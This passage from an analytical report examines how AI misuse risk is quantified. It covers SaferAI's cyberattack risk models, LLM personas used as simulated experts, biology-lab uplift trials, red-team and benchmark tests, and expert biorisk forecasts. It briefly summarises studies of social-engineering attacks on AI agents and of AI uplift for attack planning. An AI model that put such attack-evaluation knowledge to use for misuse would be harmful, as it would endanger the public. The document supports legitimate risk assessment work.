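Here N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in band i, and pᵢ is the share expected from a perfectly calibrated expert. χ²₃ is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how much such counts vary by chance. The score is therefore roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off.

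An expert's weight falls steeply as more true answers land outside their 90% ranges. On a test of 20 questions, with the true answers spread evenly above and below the expert's middle values, an expert with two answers outside the ranges scores 1, one with six scores about 0.10, and one with eight scores about 0.006. If their ranges are equally informative, the third expert gets less than a hundredth of the first expert's weight.

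Weighting experts by performance does not always change the answer. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) re-examined a 2019 study in which ice-sheet experts used Cooke's protocol to forecast sea-level rise. For 2050 under high warming, the performance-weighted median was close to the equally weighted one.

For misuse, the harder problem is finding good test questions. Organisers could ask about last year's ransom payments, but an expert who knows crime statistics may still be a poor judge of how a new AI system will change those statistics. SaferAI instead checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average also gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38. This check compares experts with one another, so it cannot detect an error they all share.

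### Nine models of cyberattack

In December 2025 SaferAI and a group of outside researchers published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which extended the pilot to nine complete attacks. The team chose them from a long list of possible attacks, whose types came partly from a Google DeepMind study of real incidents. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, it considered each attack's plausibility, its past frequency, and whether AI was likely to make it more harmful. The last criterion matters for reading the results, because a team that selects attacks where it expects AI to help will probably find that AI helps with most of them.

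The team next estimated each attack's yearly harm in a world without useful AI. It multiplied the usual factors for expected harm, but split attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. The figures came from police and government agencies, security companies, news reports and case studies, mostly from the two or three years before AI use spread among criminals. A specialist then reviewed each model. Reviewers may accept finished figures too readily, so the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it gave one reviewer. Murray and colleagues report in their paper on the general method that he objected to all three, which is reassuring, although the team tested only one person.

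SaferAI broke down the chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It lists 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. SaferAI selected the tactics that each attack needs and assumed that the attacker must succeed at all of them. The probability of each is conditional on success in the one before, so the probabilities can be multiplied, and small changes compound. If an attack has six steps with a 60% chance each, it succeeds 4.7% of the time. If AI raises every step to 70%, it succeeds 11.8% of the time, two and a half times as often.

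To connect these factors to an AI system, the team looked at more than 20 benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. *BountyBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can detect, exploit and patch 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Each factor in a risk model depends on one of these two benchmarks. Neither tests whether an AI can deceive people, which is a serious gap for phishing.

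Estimating AI's effect was the expensive part. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small firms. The model of that attack has ten factors, and the experts estimated each factor at five levels of benchmark difficulty. Each expert therefore had to provide 50 sets of four numbers, with reasons, and then revise them after a discussion led by superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments). To shorten the task, the team did not ask about steps that succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. SaferAI estimated that one such study costs about $10,000 and takes about eight weeks.

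For the other eight attacks, the numbers came from simulated experts, which are language models instructed to answer as particular people. SaferAI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas with different careers in cybersecurity. It prompted the model to analyze the benchmark task, make a first estimate, check for overconfidence and give a final answer. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

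The final step was a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values and records the results. In each round, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get a yearly harm. Using one expert per round preserves that person's overall optimism or pessimism. If the computer took each factor from a different expert, high and low estimates would tend to cancel, and the range of possible harm would look too narrow.

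### The order that came out

The table shows the direction of change in expected yearly harm when attackers have unrestricted use of the best AI available in late 2025. Attacker levels run from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the top operations of the most capable states).

| Attack | Attacker level | Source of estimates for AI's effect | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and business email fraud | 1 | Simulated experts | Largest rise |
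| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Simulated experts | Rise |
| Theft and sale of network access | 2 | Simulated experts | Rise |
| Denial of service | 3 | Simulated experts | Rise |
| Ransomware against small firms | 3 | Human and simulated experts | Rise |
| Ransomware against large firms | 3 | Simulated experts | Fall |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | Simulated experts | Rise |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | Simulated experts | Rise |
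| Espionage | 5 | Simulated experts | Fall |

Any ranking of the nine attacks therefore depends largely on estimates from simulated experts. It also compares proportional changes rather than marginal risk, so an attack with a larger baseline than phishing could add more dollars of harm even if its proportional increase is smaller.

Outside phishing, the rise did not follow the attackers' skill, and no single factor drove it in every case. The simulated experts said phishing ranked first because AI can already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. That explanation is believable, but it has almost nothing to do with the benchmark scores that were supposed to determine the estimate.

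SaferAI does not take the two falls as evidence that AI makes espionage or ransomware safer. It offers two explanations that work together. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of late 2025 would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, which lowered several factors slightly. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For unbounded quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses a curve whose mean is

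mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the fitted minimum and maximum and m is the best guess. Suppose the baseline damage has a best guess of $10 million and runs from $5 million to $45 million, so that its mean is $15 million. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to $11 million but gives a range of $8 million to $14 million, the mean drops to $11 million. (These figures are invented.) The expert believes that AI makes the damage worse, and the model records a fall of more than a quarter. An analyst who ranked attacks by these means would be ranking partly by how confident the language model sounded.

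SaferAI was able to compare the simulated experts with human experts on ransomware attacks against small firms. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, and the largest difference was 15%. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiply, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human estimates also rose steadily with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, but the simulated ones were sometimes lower for a more capable AI system than for a weaker one. That cannot be right, because the stronger system was supposed to be able to do everything the weaker one could.

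If the simulated experts understated all nine attacks by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same. But their estimates run low mainly for quantities, so they probably understate attacks that AI worsens by increasing their number more than they understate others. Phishing had one of the largest rises in the number of attacks, so correcting the error would probably widen its lead. The order in the middle of the ranking is much less certain.

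SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers but considers the results useful for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to prioritise. This advice is sound for comparisons within the ransomware model, where people supplied the estimates, but too generous for comparisons between attacks. Those depend on estimates from simulated experts, which SaferAI compared with human estimates for only one of the nine attacks.

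The models also make simplifications that could affect the ranking. They assume that defences stay fixed and that attackers get round every safeguard on the AI system. The experts estimate average damage, which is hard when a few disasters account for much of the total, and Murray and colleagues expect their method to understate risk in such cases. Infrastructure sabotage is the most likely example, so it may belong higher in the ranking.

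### Testing simulated experts

The usual objection to simulated experts is that a language model may produce plausible but baseless numbers. Lorenz and Fritz tried to test this (Mario Fritz also worked on SaferAI's cyber models). Nobody can check an estimate of how often ransomware would succeed with a hypothetical AI system, so they looked for tests that any reliable estimator should pass.

In the first test, the researchers hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of five personas to predict it from the other agents' scores and descriptions. They ran this on Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The correlations between predicted and true scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. When the researchers removed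 the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions became much less accurate, and on two benchmarks the correlation became negative, so the models had evidently been using prior information about the agents.

The simulated experts were poorly calibrated. Depending on the benchmark, the true score fell within their plausible ranges in 39% to 80% of cases. Predicting a benchmark score from similar scores is also much easier than predicting crime. The task is like one of Cooke's test questions that happens to suit the language model's strengths.

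Lorenz and Fritz also reran human studies. On the malware pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from one human group by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by almost 17. On SaferAI's ransomware study, the simulated panels matched people well on probabilities but not on counts. The table gives the median estimates for the most capable AI system considered. The last column is the product of the other two.

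| Panel | Attackers | Attempts per attacker per year | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

SaferAI's simulated experts underestimated quantities, but Opus 4.1 gave far higher estimates than the people did. Modelers therefore can't safely assume that simulated experts are cautious and scale up their answers to compensate. Both panels in the table mentioned the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but weighted them very differently.

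The choice of language model affected the estimates more than the choice of persona. In the first round, different personas on the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart on average, while the same persona on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the personas had seen a summary of one another's answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. SaferAI ran all five of its personas on one model, so its simulated panel probably provides little more information than a single expert would. Using several models would be an easy improvement, and the spread between their answers would be a better guide to uncertainty.

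The wording of one question caused a large disagreement between the human experts and the simulated ones. The worksheet for the ransomware study stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. It then asked for the average ransom. The human experts took this to mean the average among victims who pay. In each simulated panel, four of five personas started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. After the researchers reworded the question, every simulated expert's first estimate for the weakest AI system was within 6% of $550,000. Since $165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000, the same confusion might explain the largest gaps that SaferAI found, although SaferAI used a different model.

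The group discussion made the mistake worse. One Opus persona had read the question as the humans did and answered $575,000. After a summary showed that the other four answers were much lower, it called itself an outlier and cut its answer to $275,000. Anonymous feedback should protect a lone expert who is right, but here the only persona with a correct answer moved toward the four wrong ones.

Other researchers are more cautious about using language models this way. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compares language models with human participants on cybersecurity scenarios and concludes that the models can support expert judgement but not replace it. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) warns that readers may mistake simulated answers for expert consensus. This is a real danger for a ranking, because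 readers can't tell from a table of nine attacks whether experts or models supplied the numbers.

### How far AI has passed the benchmarks

SaferAI's estimates for "current" AI describe October 2025. For Cybench, SaferAI assumes a system like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the tasks, a level SaferAI called state of the art. About six months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the model solved every Cybench task it was given in all ten trials. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also scored 100%, and Anthropic regards the benchmark as saturated.

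It is harder to tell how close BountyBench is to saturation. SaferAI's level for late 2025 is 12.5%, which was the best score for detecting flaws without a hint about where they are. The same agent could patch 90% of the flaws, so the benchmark looks much closer to saturation when judged by patching. In the scores that Lorenz and Fritz took from the benchmark's website in December 2025, 12.5% was still the highest for detection, but all the scores belonged to models that are now old.

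Other tests suggest that AI has moved well beyond that level. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete reliably was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

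Anyone using the nine models now should therefore start from SaferAI's second set of results, for AI that solves every task in both benchmarks. Total harm in that set is again significantly higher, but the estimates are also weakest there, because as tasks got harder, human experts disagreed more about quantities and the gap between human and simulated estimates widened. The models have no level above this one, so they give the same estimate for a system that just manages the hardest Cybench task and one that is far better. Murray and colleagues required benchmarks on which the best systems score well below the maximum, which is no longer true of Cybench.

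The baseline is also going out of date. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that attacks without AI will become hard to find as criminals build AI into their ordinary work. Analysts may then have to run experiments with recruited participants to measure the difference AI makes.

### Many small estimates or one overall judgement

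A more basic dispute is whether experts should estimate the factors at all. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who had given SaferAI feedback on the pilot, suggested giving cybersecurity experts a full description of the new AI system and asking them directly how much yearly damage it would cause. He expected this to be more accurate than multiplying estimates for individual steps.

His main reason was that the multiplication leaves out effects that could change the total enormously. If an attack becomes very profitable, the number of attempts may soar. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. Experts can allow for these effects when asked to estimate total damage, but not when asked about a single step.

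Invented figures can show the first of these effects. Suppose AI turns out to be either weak or strong, with equal probability. If it is weak, there are 10 attacks and 10% succeed. If it is strong, there are 30 attacks and 30% succeed. The expected number of successes is the average of 1 and 9, which is 5. A model that treats the two factors as independent multiplies an average of 20 attacks by an average success rate of 20% and gets 4. The gap grows when the factors vary more, and it differs between kinds of attack, so it can change their ranking. Defenders' reactions would have the opposite effect.

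SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to answer, and cited older research in which breaking a question into parts had improved people's estimates. It also worried that experts asked for a total would imagine different attacks without saying so. If one pictured a wave of small frauds and another a single catastrophe, their estimates would differ for reasons unrelated to the evidence. With narrow questions, the organisers can at least make sure that everybody is estimating the same thing.

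Its other argument was that a single total does not show where the harm comes from, which defenders need to know. In the ransomware model, for example, gaining higher privileges was a greater obstacle for attackers without AI than moving between machines. With the AI of late 2025, moving between machines became the greater obstacle. A company could use that to decide which defence to strengthen, and an evaluator could use it to choose the next test.

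Roger was unimpressed by the argument that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. If experts agree about every part but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. The organisers then settle that disagreement themselves by choosing the model, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

SaferAI conceded that it was unsure whether the gain from asking narrow questions survives when the answers are recombined, and that the biggest drawback of its models was probably that they are fixed. Murray and colleagues had already acknowledged that a finer breakdown misses some routes an expert would have allowed for intuitively. They also acknowledged that if experts picture different methods at each step, the product of their estimates may not describe any possible attack. Adding the missing connections takes many more estimates. Jackson and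 colleagues note that ten factors have 45 pairs, each with a correlation to estimate, but they consider the usual assumption that the factors are independent rarely justified.

Roger has the better argument about the size of the total, at least until the models include attackers' and defenders' reactions. SaferAI's breakdown is more useful for finding the step where AI helps most, because an overall judgement doesn't identify that step. Ranking misuse routes requires the totals, so the breakdown alone is a weak basis for a ranking. SaferAI hopes to collect both kinds of estimate and use the overall ones to correct the detailed ones, but had not yet had the time or money. Even a small version would help. Nine experts could rank the nine attacks by expected harm before they see any model, and the organisers could then check every attack whose rank changed for a missing factor or a misread question.

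## Controlled trials and red-team tests

Researchers can measure one of the factors that SaferAI's experts had to estimate. They give people or AI agents an attack, or part of one, to carry out under set conditions, and count how often they succeed. The result is a conditional probability:

test success rate = P(success | attempt, skill, time limit, AI system, safeguards)

A controlled trial or red-team test measures how often people succeed under conditions the testers choose. The success rate will usually change if the testers allow more time, recruit more skilled people or switch off the AI system's refusals. Everyone in a test has also agreed to attempt the task. The test therefore helps estimate only one factor of expected harm, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and leaves the number of attempts as uncertain as before.

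### Kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that an AI model attempts on its own. For hacking, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) combined public sets of security questions with 40 puzzles that required the model to find a hidden piece of text. For everyday laboratory work, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. Evaluators can easily rerun a benchmark on every new model, but the score measures how the model performs alone, and many attackers are people who may use the model badly.

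In a red-team test, people or AI agents play the attacker and look for a method that works. A single success proves that the attack is possible under the test's conditions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't show whether the model would help attackers in general, because there is often no comparison with people who lack the model. The paper cites an exception from RAND, which randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans did not differ significantly in viability, but the models dated from the summer of 2023.

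Simulated networks test whether an AI agent can carry out an attack from start to finish, which separate puzzles cannot test. Each network is a set of connected machines that an attacker has to break into in stages. The UK's AI Security Institute runs such simulations, and The Decoder reported that a new version of Claude Mythos was the first model to complete all of them. Like Cybench, these simulations can no longer measure how much stronger the next model is.

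In a randomised uplift trial, researchers randomly choose which participants may use the AI system and estimate uplift as the difference between the groups' success rates. These trials are slow and usually small. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies on misuse and ordinary work. The studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants.

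### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. The research group Active Site ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together model the production of a virus.

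Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to a group with internet access and 77 to a group that also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. They then worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

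The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a result that surprised most forecasters.

Such small counts are compatible with a wide range of effects. By the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate intervals for proportions, the 95% interval for the true completion rate is 2.0% to 12.6% with the models and 2.8% to 14.5% without them. To find the upper limit for the difference, Hong and colleagues combined the first group's distance from its upper limit with the second group's distance from its lower limit:

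upper limit = (5.2 − 6.6) + √((12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²) = 6.9 percentage points

The same calculation with the opposite limits gives −9.9 points. The trial therefore could not rule out that language models roughly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.5%. As a ratio, the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about three quarters to a rate more than two and a half times as high. The trial did rule out the 21.6-point rise that the team had planned for. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* expresses some confidence that there was no large effect.

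A doubling could still change a ranking. In the first section's invented comparison, the mass-harm attack had the smallest marginal risk, $0.5 million a year, because AI raised its chance of success only from 1.9% to 2%. If AI doubled that chance to 3.8%, the marginal risk would be $9.5 million a year, three times that of fraud, and the attack would rank first.

The trial was too small to detect a doubling because so few people in either group finished. The table shows how many participants each group needs for a 90% chance of detecting a real effect with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the standard Hong and colleagues used in planning. The top row uses their planning assumption. The next row doubles the rate they observed in the internet group, and the last two use the invented figures for the mass-harm attack.

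| Success without AI | Success with AI | Participants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 350 |
| 1.9% | 3.8% | 1,300 |
| 1.9% | 2.0% | 330,000 |

With enough money, researchers could recruit 700 novices, but not 660,000. Large samples are easier to get in software tests, because an AI agent can attack a simulated network thousands of times.

Participants with language models also did better on most of the trial's other outcomes. They had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, but Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. The group with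 language models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked.

After the trial, the team pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

### Missing skill or bad advice

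Novices may have failed because laboratory work requires practice that no text can replace, or because the models' advice was wrong. The difference matters for a ranking because a better model can correct bad advice within months.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One of the core tasks required a plan, which participants could work out on a computer, before any work by hand. In the group with language models, 60 people requested materials and 12 completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could work, so 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded. Hands-on skill had seemed to be the bottleneck because the trial's records credited 56 of the 60 with a correct choice. The 2025 models had often given wrong advice, but the 2026 models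 that the researchers checked no longer made the same mistakes.

If better advice had led all 60 people to use a workable plan, and 41% of them had carried it out, about 25 of the group's 77 members (32%) would have completed the task, compared with the actual 16% and the internet group's 18%. This rough estimate probably overstates the effect of better advice, because the people who found a workable plan in 2025 may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, the trial is only weak evidence that the need for hands-on skill will keep protecting against misuse of newer models. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing from their own laboratory experience that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. The 41% supports their argument, but only for one simplified task that is far from a complete project.

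Evidence from human trials of newer models is still limited. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection gave novices five hours to write a plan for a biological attack, using either an early version of its Beam model or the existing model Kimi K3. The trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

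### When every attempt fails

Tests of the most serious attacks often end without a single success. If the true chance of success is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. For ten failed attempts, the rule gives 30% and the exact answer is 26%, so the approximation is good enough even for small tests. The rule also applies to events over time, so thirty years without an attack are compatible with a true rate of one per decade.

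The bound on the success rate applies to a single attempt, but there may be many attackers. Twenty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 14%. If ten attackers each made one independent attempt at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 78%.

The assumption that runs are independent is also optimistic for tests of AI. An agent can fail a hundred times because it misreads the same file on every run, and the later runs then add little information to the first. An attacker who notices the mistake and corrects it may succeed at once.

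Ranking routes by the upper bounds from this rule can mislead. If one route has no successes in ten attempts and another has none in 100, the bounds are 26% and 3%, but the whole difference comes from the amount of testing. The ranking would be a sensible way to decide which route needs more tests, but a poor guide to which is more dangerous.

### Errors in both directions

A test can understate what attackers could do when its participants use the AI system badly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that language models working alone often beat novices using language models. Agents working alone can also fail to apply knowledge they have. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) asked AI agents to choose the next experiment in 20 real research projects. The best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria, but one-sentence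 hints showed that they already had the knowledge they needed.

In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with language models never uploaded an image, although pictures could have helped the models diagnose problems. But Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Skill in using the models may matter more than time spent with them, and one practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected that a complete beginner might do much better after six months of practice.

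Time limits and outdated models can both make a trial understate the risk. Eight weeks is long for an experiment, but a determined attacker could take longer. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, noted in an article for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, that four new frontier models appeared during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, so developers are unlikely to repeat it for every release. Righetti proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run in between.

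Other features of tests make attacks look easier than they are. Active Site gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials. Participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project, and nobody tried to stop them. Similarly, a simulated network may have no security staff to notice an intruding agent and shut down the machine.

The choice of comparison group can also exaggerate a new model's effect. Hong and colleagues blocked all language models for the internet group, which was right for measuring what AI adds in total. But to measure the marginal risk of one more release, a developer needs to compare the new model with one that is already available, as Reflection did.

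Skipping part of a route affects uplift in a less obvious way. Suppose AI raises the success rate on the tested steps from 6% to 12%, and the untested steps succeed 10% of the time with or without it. The success rate for the whole route then rises from 0.6% to 1.2%. AI still doubles it, but the increase is 0.6 percentage points instead of 6, and marginal risk depends on the increase. If AI also doubles success on the untested steps, the whole route goes from 0.6% to 2.4%. The test would then have exaggerated the increase but understated the ratio. (All these figures are invented.)

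### Whether the results share a scale

Tests of different misuse routes produce numbers that look comparable. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). In *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025), AI assistance raised 30 novices' completion rate on phishing tasks by 400% and cut their time by 57%. Together with the laboratory ratio of 0.79, these results seem to rank phishing first, computer-based biology second and laboratory work last.

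That order would be meaningless as a ranking of misuse because each ratio counts a different thing. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, the phishing study counted finished tasks, and Hong and colleagues counted people who completed a long sequence of physical work. Counting finished phishing tasks doesn't measure whether anyone would be deceived. Persuasion trials usually measure how far people's opinions move, and the AI Security Institute tracks hacking ability by the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably. Converting any of these units into another requires assumptions about the rest of the attack.

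*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may provide much more uplift for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This comparison helps locate the bottleneck within a biological route, though the biology studies also used different tasks and models.

Even within one route, the success rate depends on who designs the test. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that attacks on AI agents succeeded 84.3% of the time when people wrote them, while the best set written by a language model succeeded 31.3% of the time. The model-written attacks asked for unrealistic sums and referred to information that did not exist. An evaluator who had only those attacks would have thought the agent much safer than it was.

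Gupta and colleagues came closest to comparing misuses on a common scale. They asked people with limited scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group planned without the AI model, then used it to revise their plans the next day. A second group never used the model, and a third used it from the start. Experts who did not know which group had written each plan scored its accuracy and completeness and estimated its chances of success as percentages. The researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks.

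The results don't show that radiological attacks gain the most from AI, because an equally large gain in another field could have missed statistical significance if the scores there varied more. The comparison between first and revised plans can't isolate the model's effect, because no group revised its plans without the model, and a second day's work might have improved them anyway. The percentages are also expert judgements about plans that nobody carried out. If nuclear specialists are stricter than chemists, the scores for the two fields will differ even when the plans are equally good. Evaluators could measure differences in strictness by having some experts score plans from several fields.

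Even if trials measured success on a shared scale, their results would still need to be converted into harm. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with only a twofold rise in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The conversion will differ for phishing, because an attacker can try thousands of targets in a day and a small gain in the success rate can immediately produce more victims.

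## Expert forecasts compared with what happened

Ranking misuse routes from test results requires forecasting how many people will try each route and how much harm will follow. A few expert panels have made forecasts that are now old enough to check. For a ranking, putting the forecasts in the wrong order matters more than setting them all too high or too low.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

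Before the results of Active Site's trial of novices were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of participants would complete all three core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With language models |
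|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast of 12% for novices without language models lies inside the trial's 95% interval for that group (2.8% to 14.5%), so it was not clearly wrong. The forecast of 27% for novices with the models is far above the interval for their group (2.0% to 12.6%).

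The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate in both columns, mostly because they overestimated novices. Their median rose by a third when language models were available, while the superforecasters' median doubled. But marginal risk depends on the increase in percentage points, and by that measure the two groups expected similar effects, 10 points for the virologists and 8 for the superforecasters. Specialists may forget how hard their work is for a beginner, but they could still estimate accurately what AI adds.

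The evidence that the groups differ is weak. The Institute used t-tests, which compare averages rather than medians. The smallest p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups did not differ) was 0.065, for virologists against everyone else on the condition with language models. The other three were 0.18, 0.24 and 0.73. If the four tests were independent, chance would produce at least one p-value as low as 0.065 about 24% of the time. The Institute also resampled the answers, and in more than 75% of the samples the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest. It calls this order robust, but the usual standard is 95%. Its ranking of individuals also suggests a difference between the groups, since the 15 most accurate people across 12 questions about the trial were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. But all 12 questions concerned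 one experiment, so a chance result could have favoured the same people repeatedly.

Respondents also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Thirty did not change their estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it, and the median for these 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable, since a trial of mid-2025 models is weak evidence about 2028. However, the choice of respondent could change the estimate used to rank biological misuse far more than the trial did.

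Answers varied much less in the second round. By then, respondents had seen the trial's result and one another's forecasts, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from new evidence. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial was 7% with the language models of 2026 and 11% with those of 2030. That looks low if, as Rodriguez and colleagues found, the 2026 models no longer make the mistakes that misled participants in 2025.

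### Benchmark progress and practical help

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model had matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. It was 1.25% in a separate scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also took measures to stop users bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

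The median respondent expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030. The researchers ran the comparison with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that AI had probably also met another of the survey's 13 conditions, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

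Taken literally, the experts' answers put the risk at 1.5% as soon as o3 passed. That estimate may also reflect faster progress in general, which experts who expected the result in the 2030s would have to imagine in order to picture it in 2026. The laboratory-trial survey gives a rough idea of whether experts did raise their estimates. Its median was still 0.3%, even though it took place after the o3 result was public and counted very costly outbreaks as well as very deadly ones. This suggests that evaluators shouldn't rely on experts to update as their conditional forecasts imply, although the panels had different members, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent.

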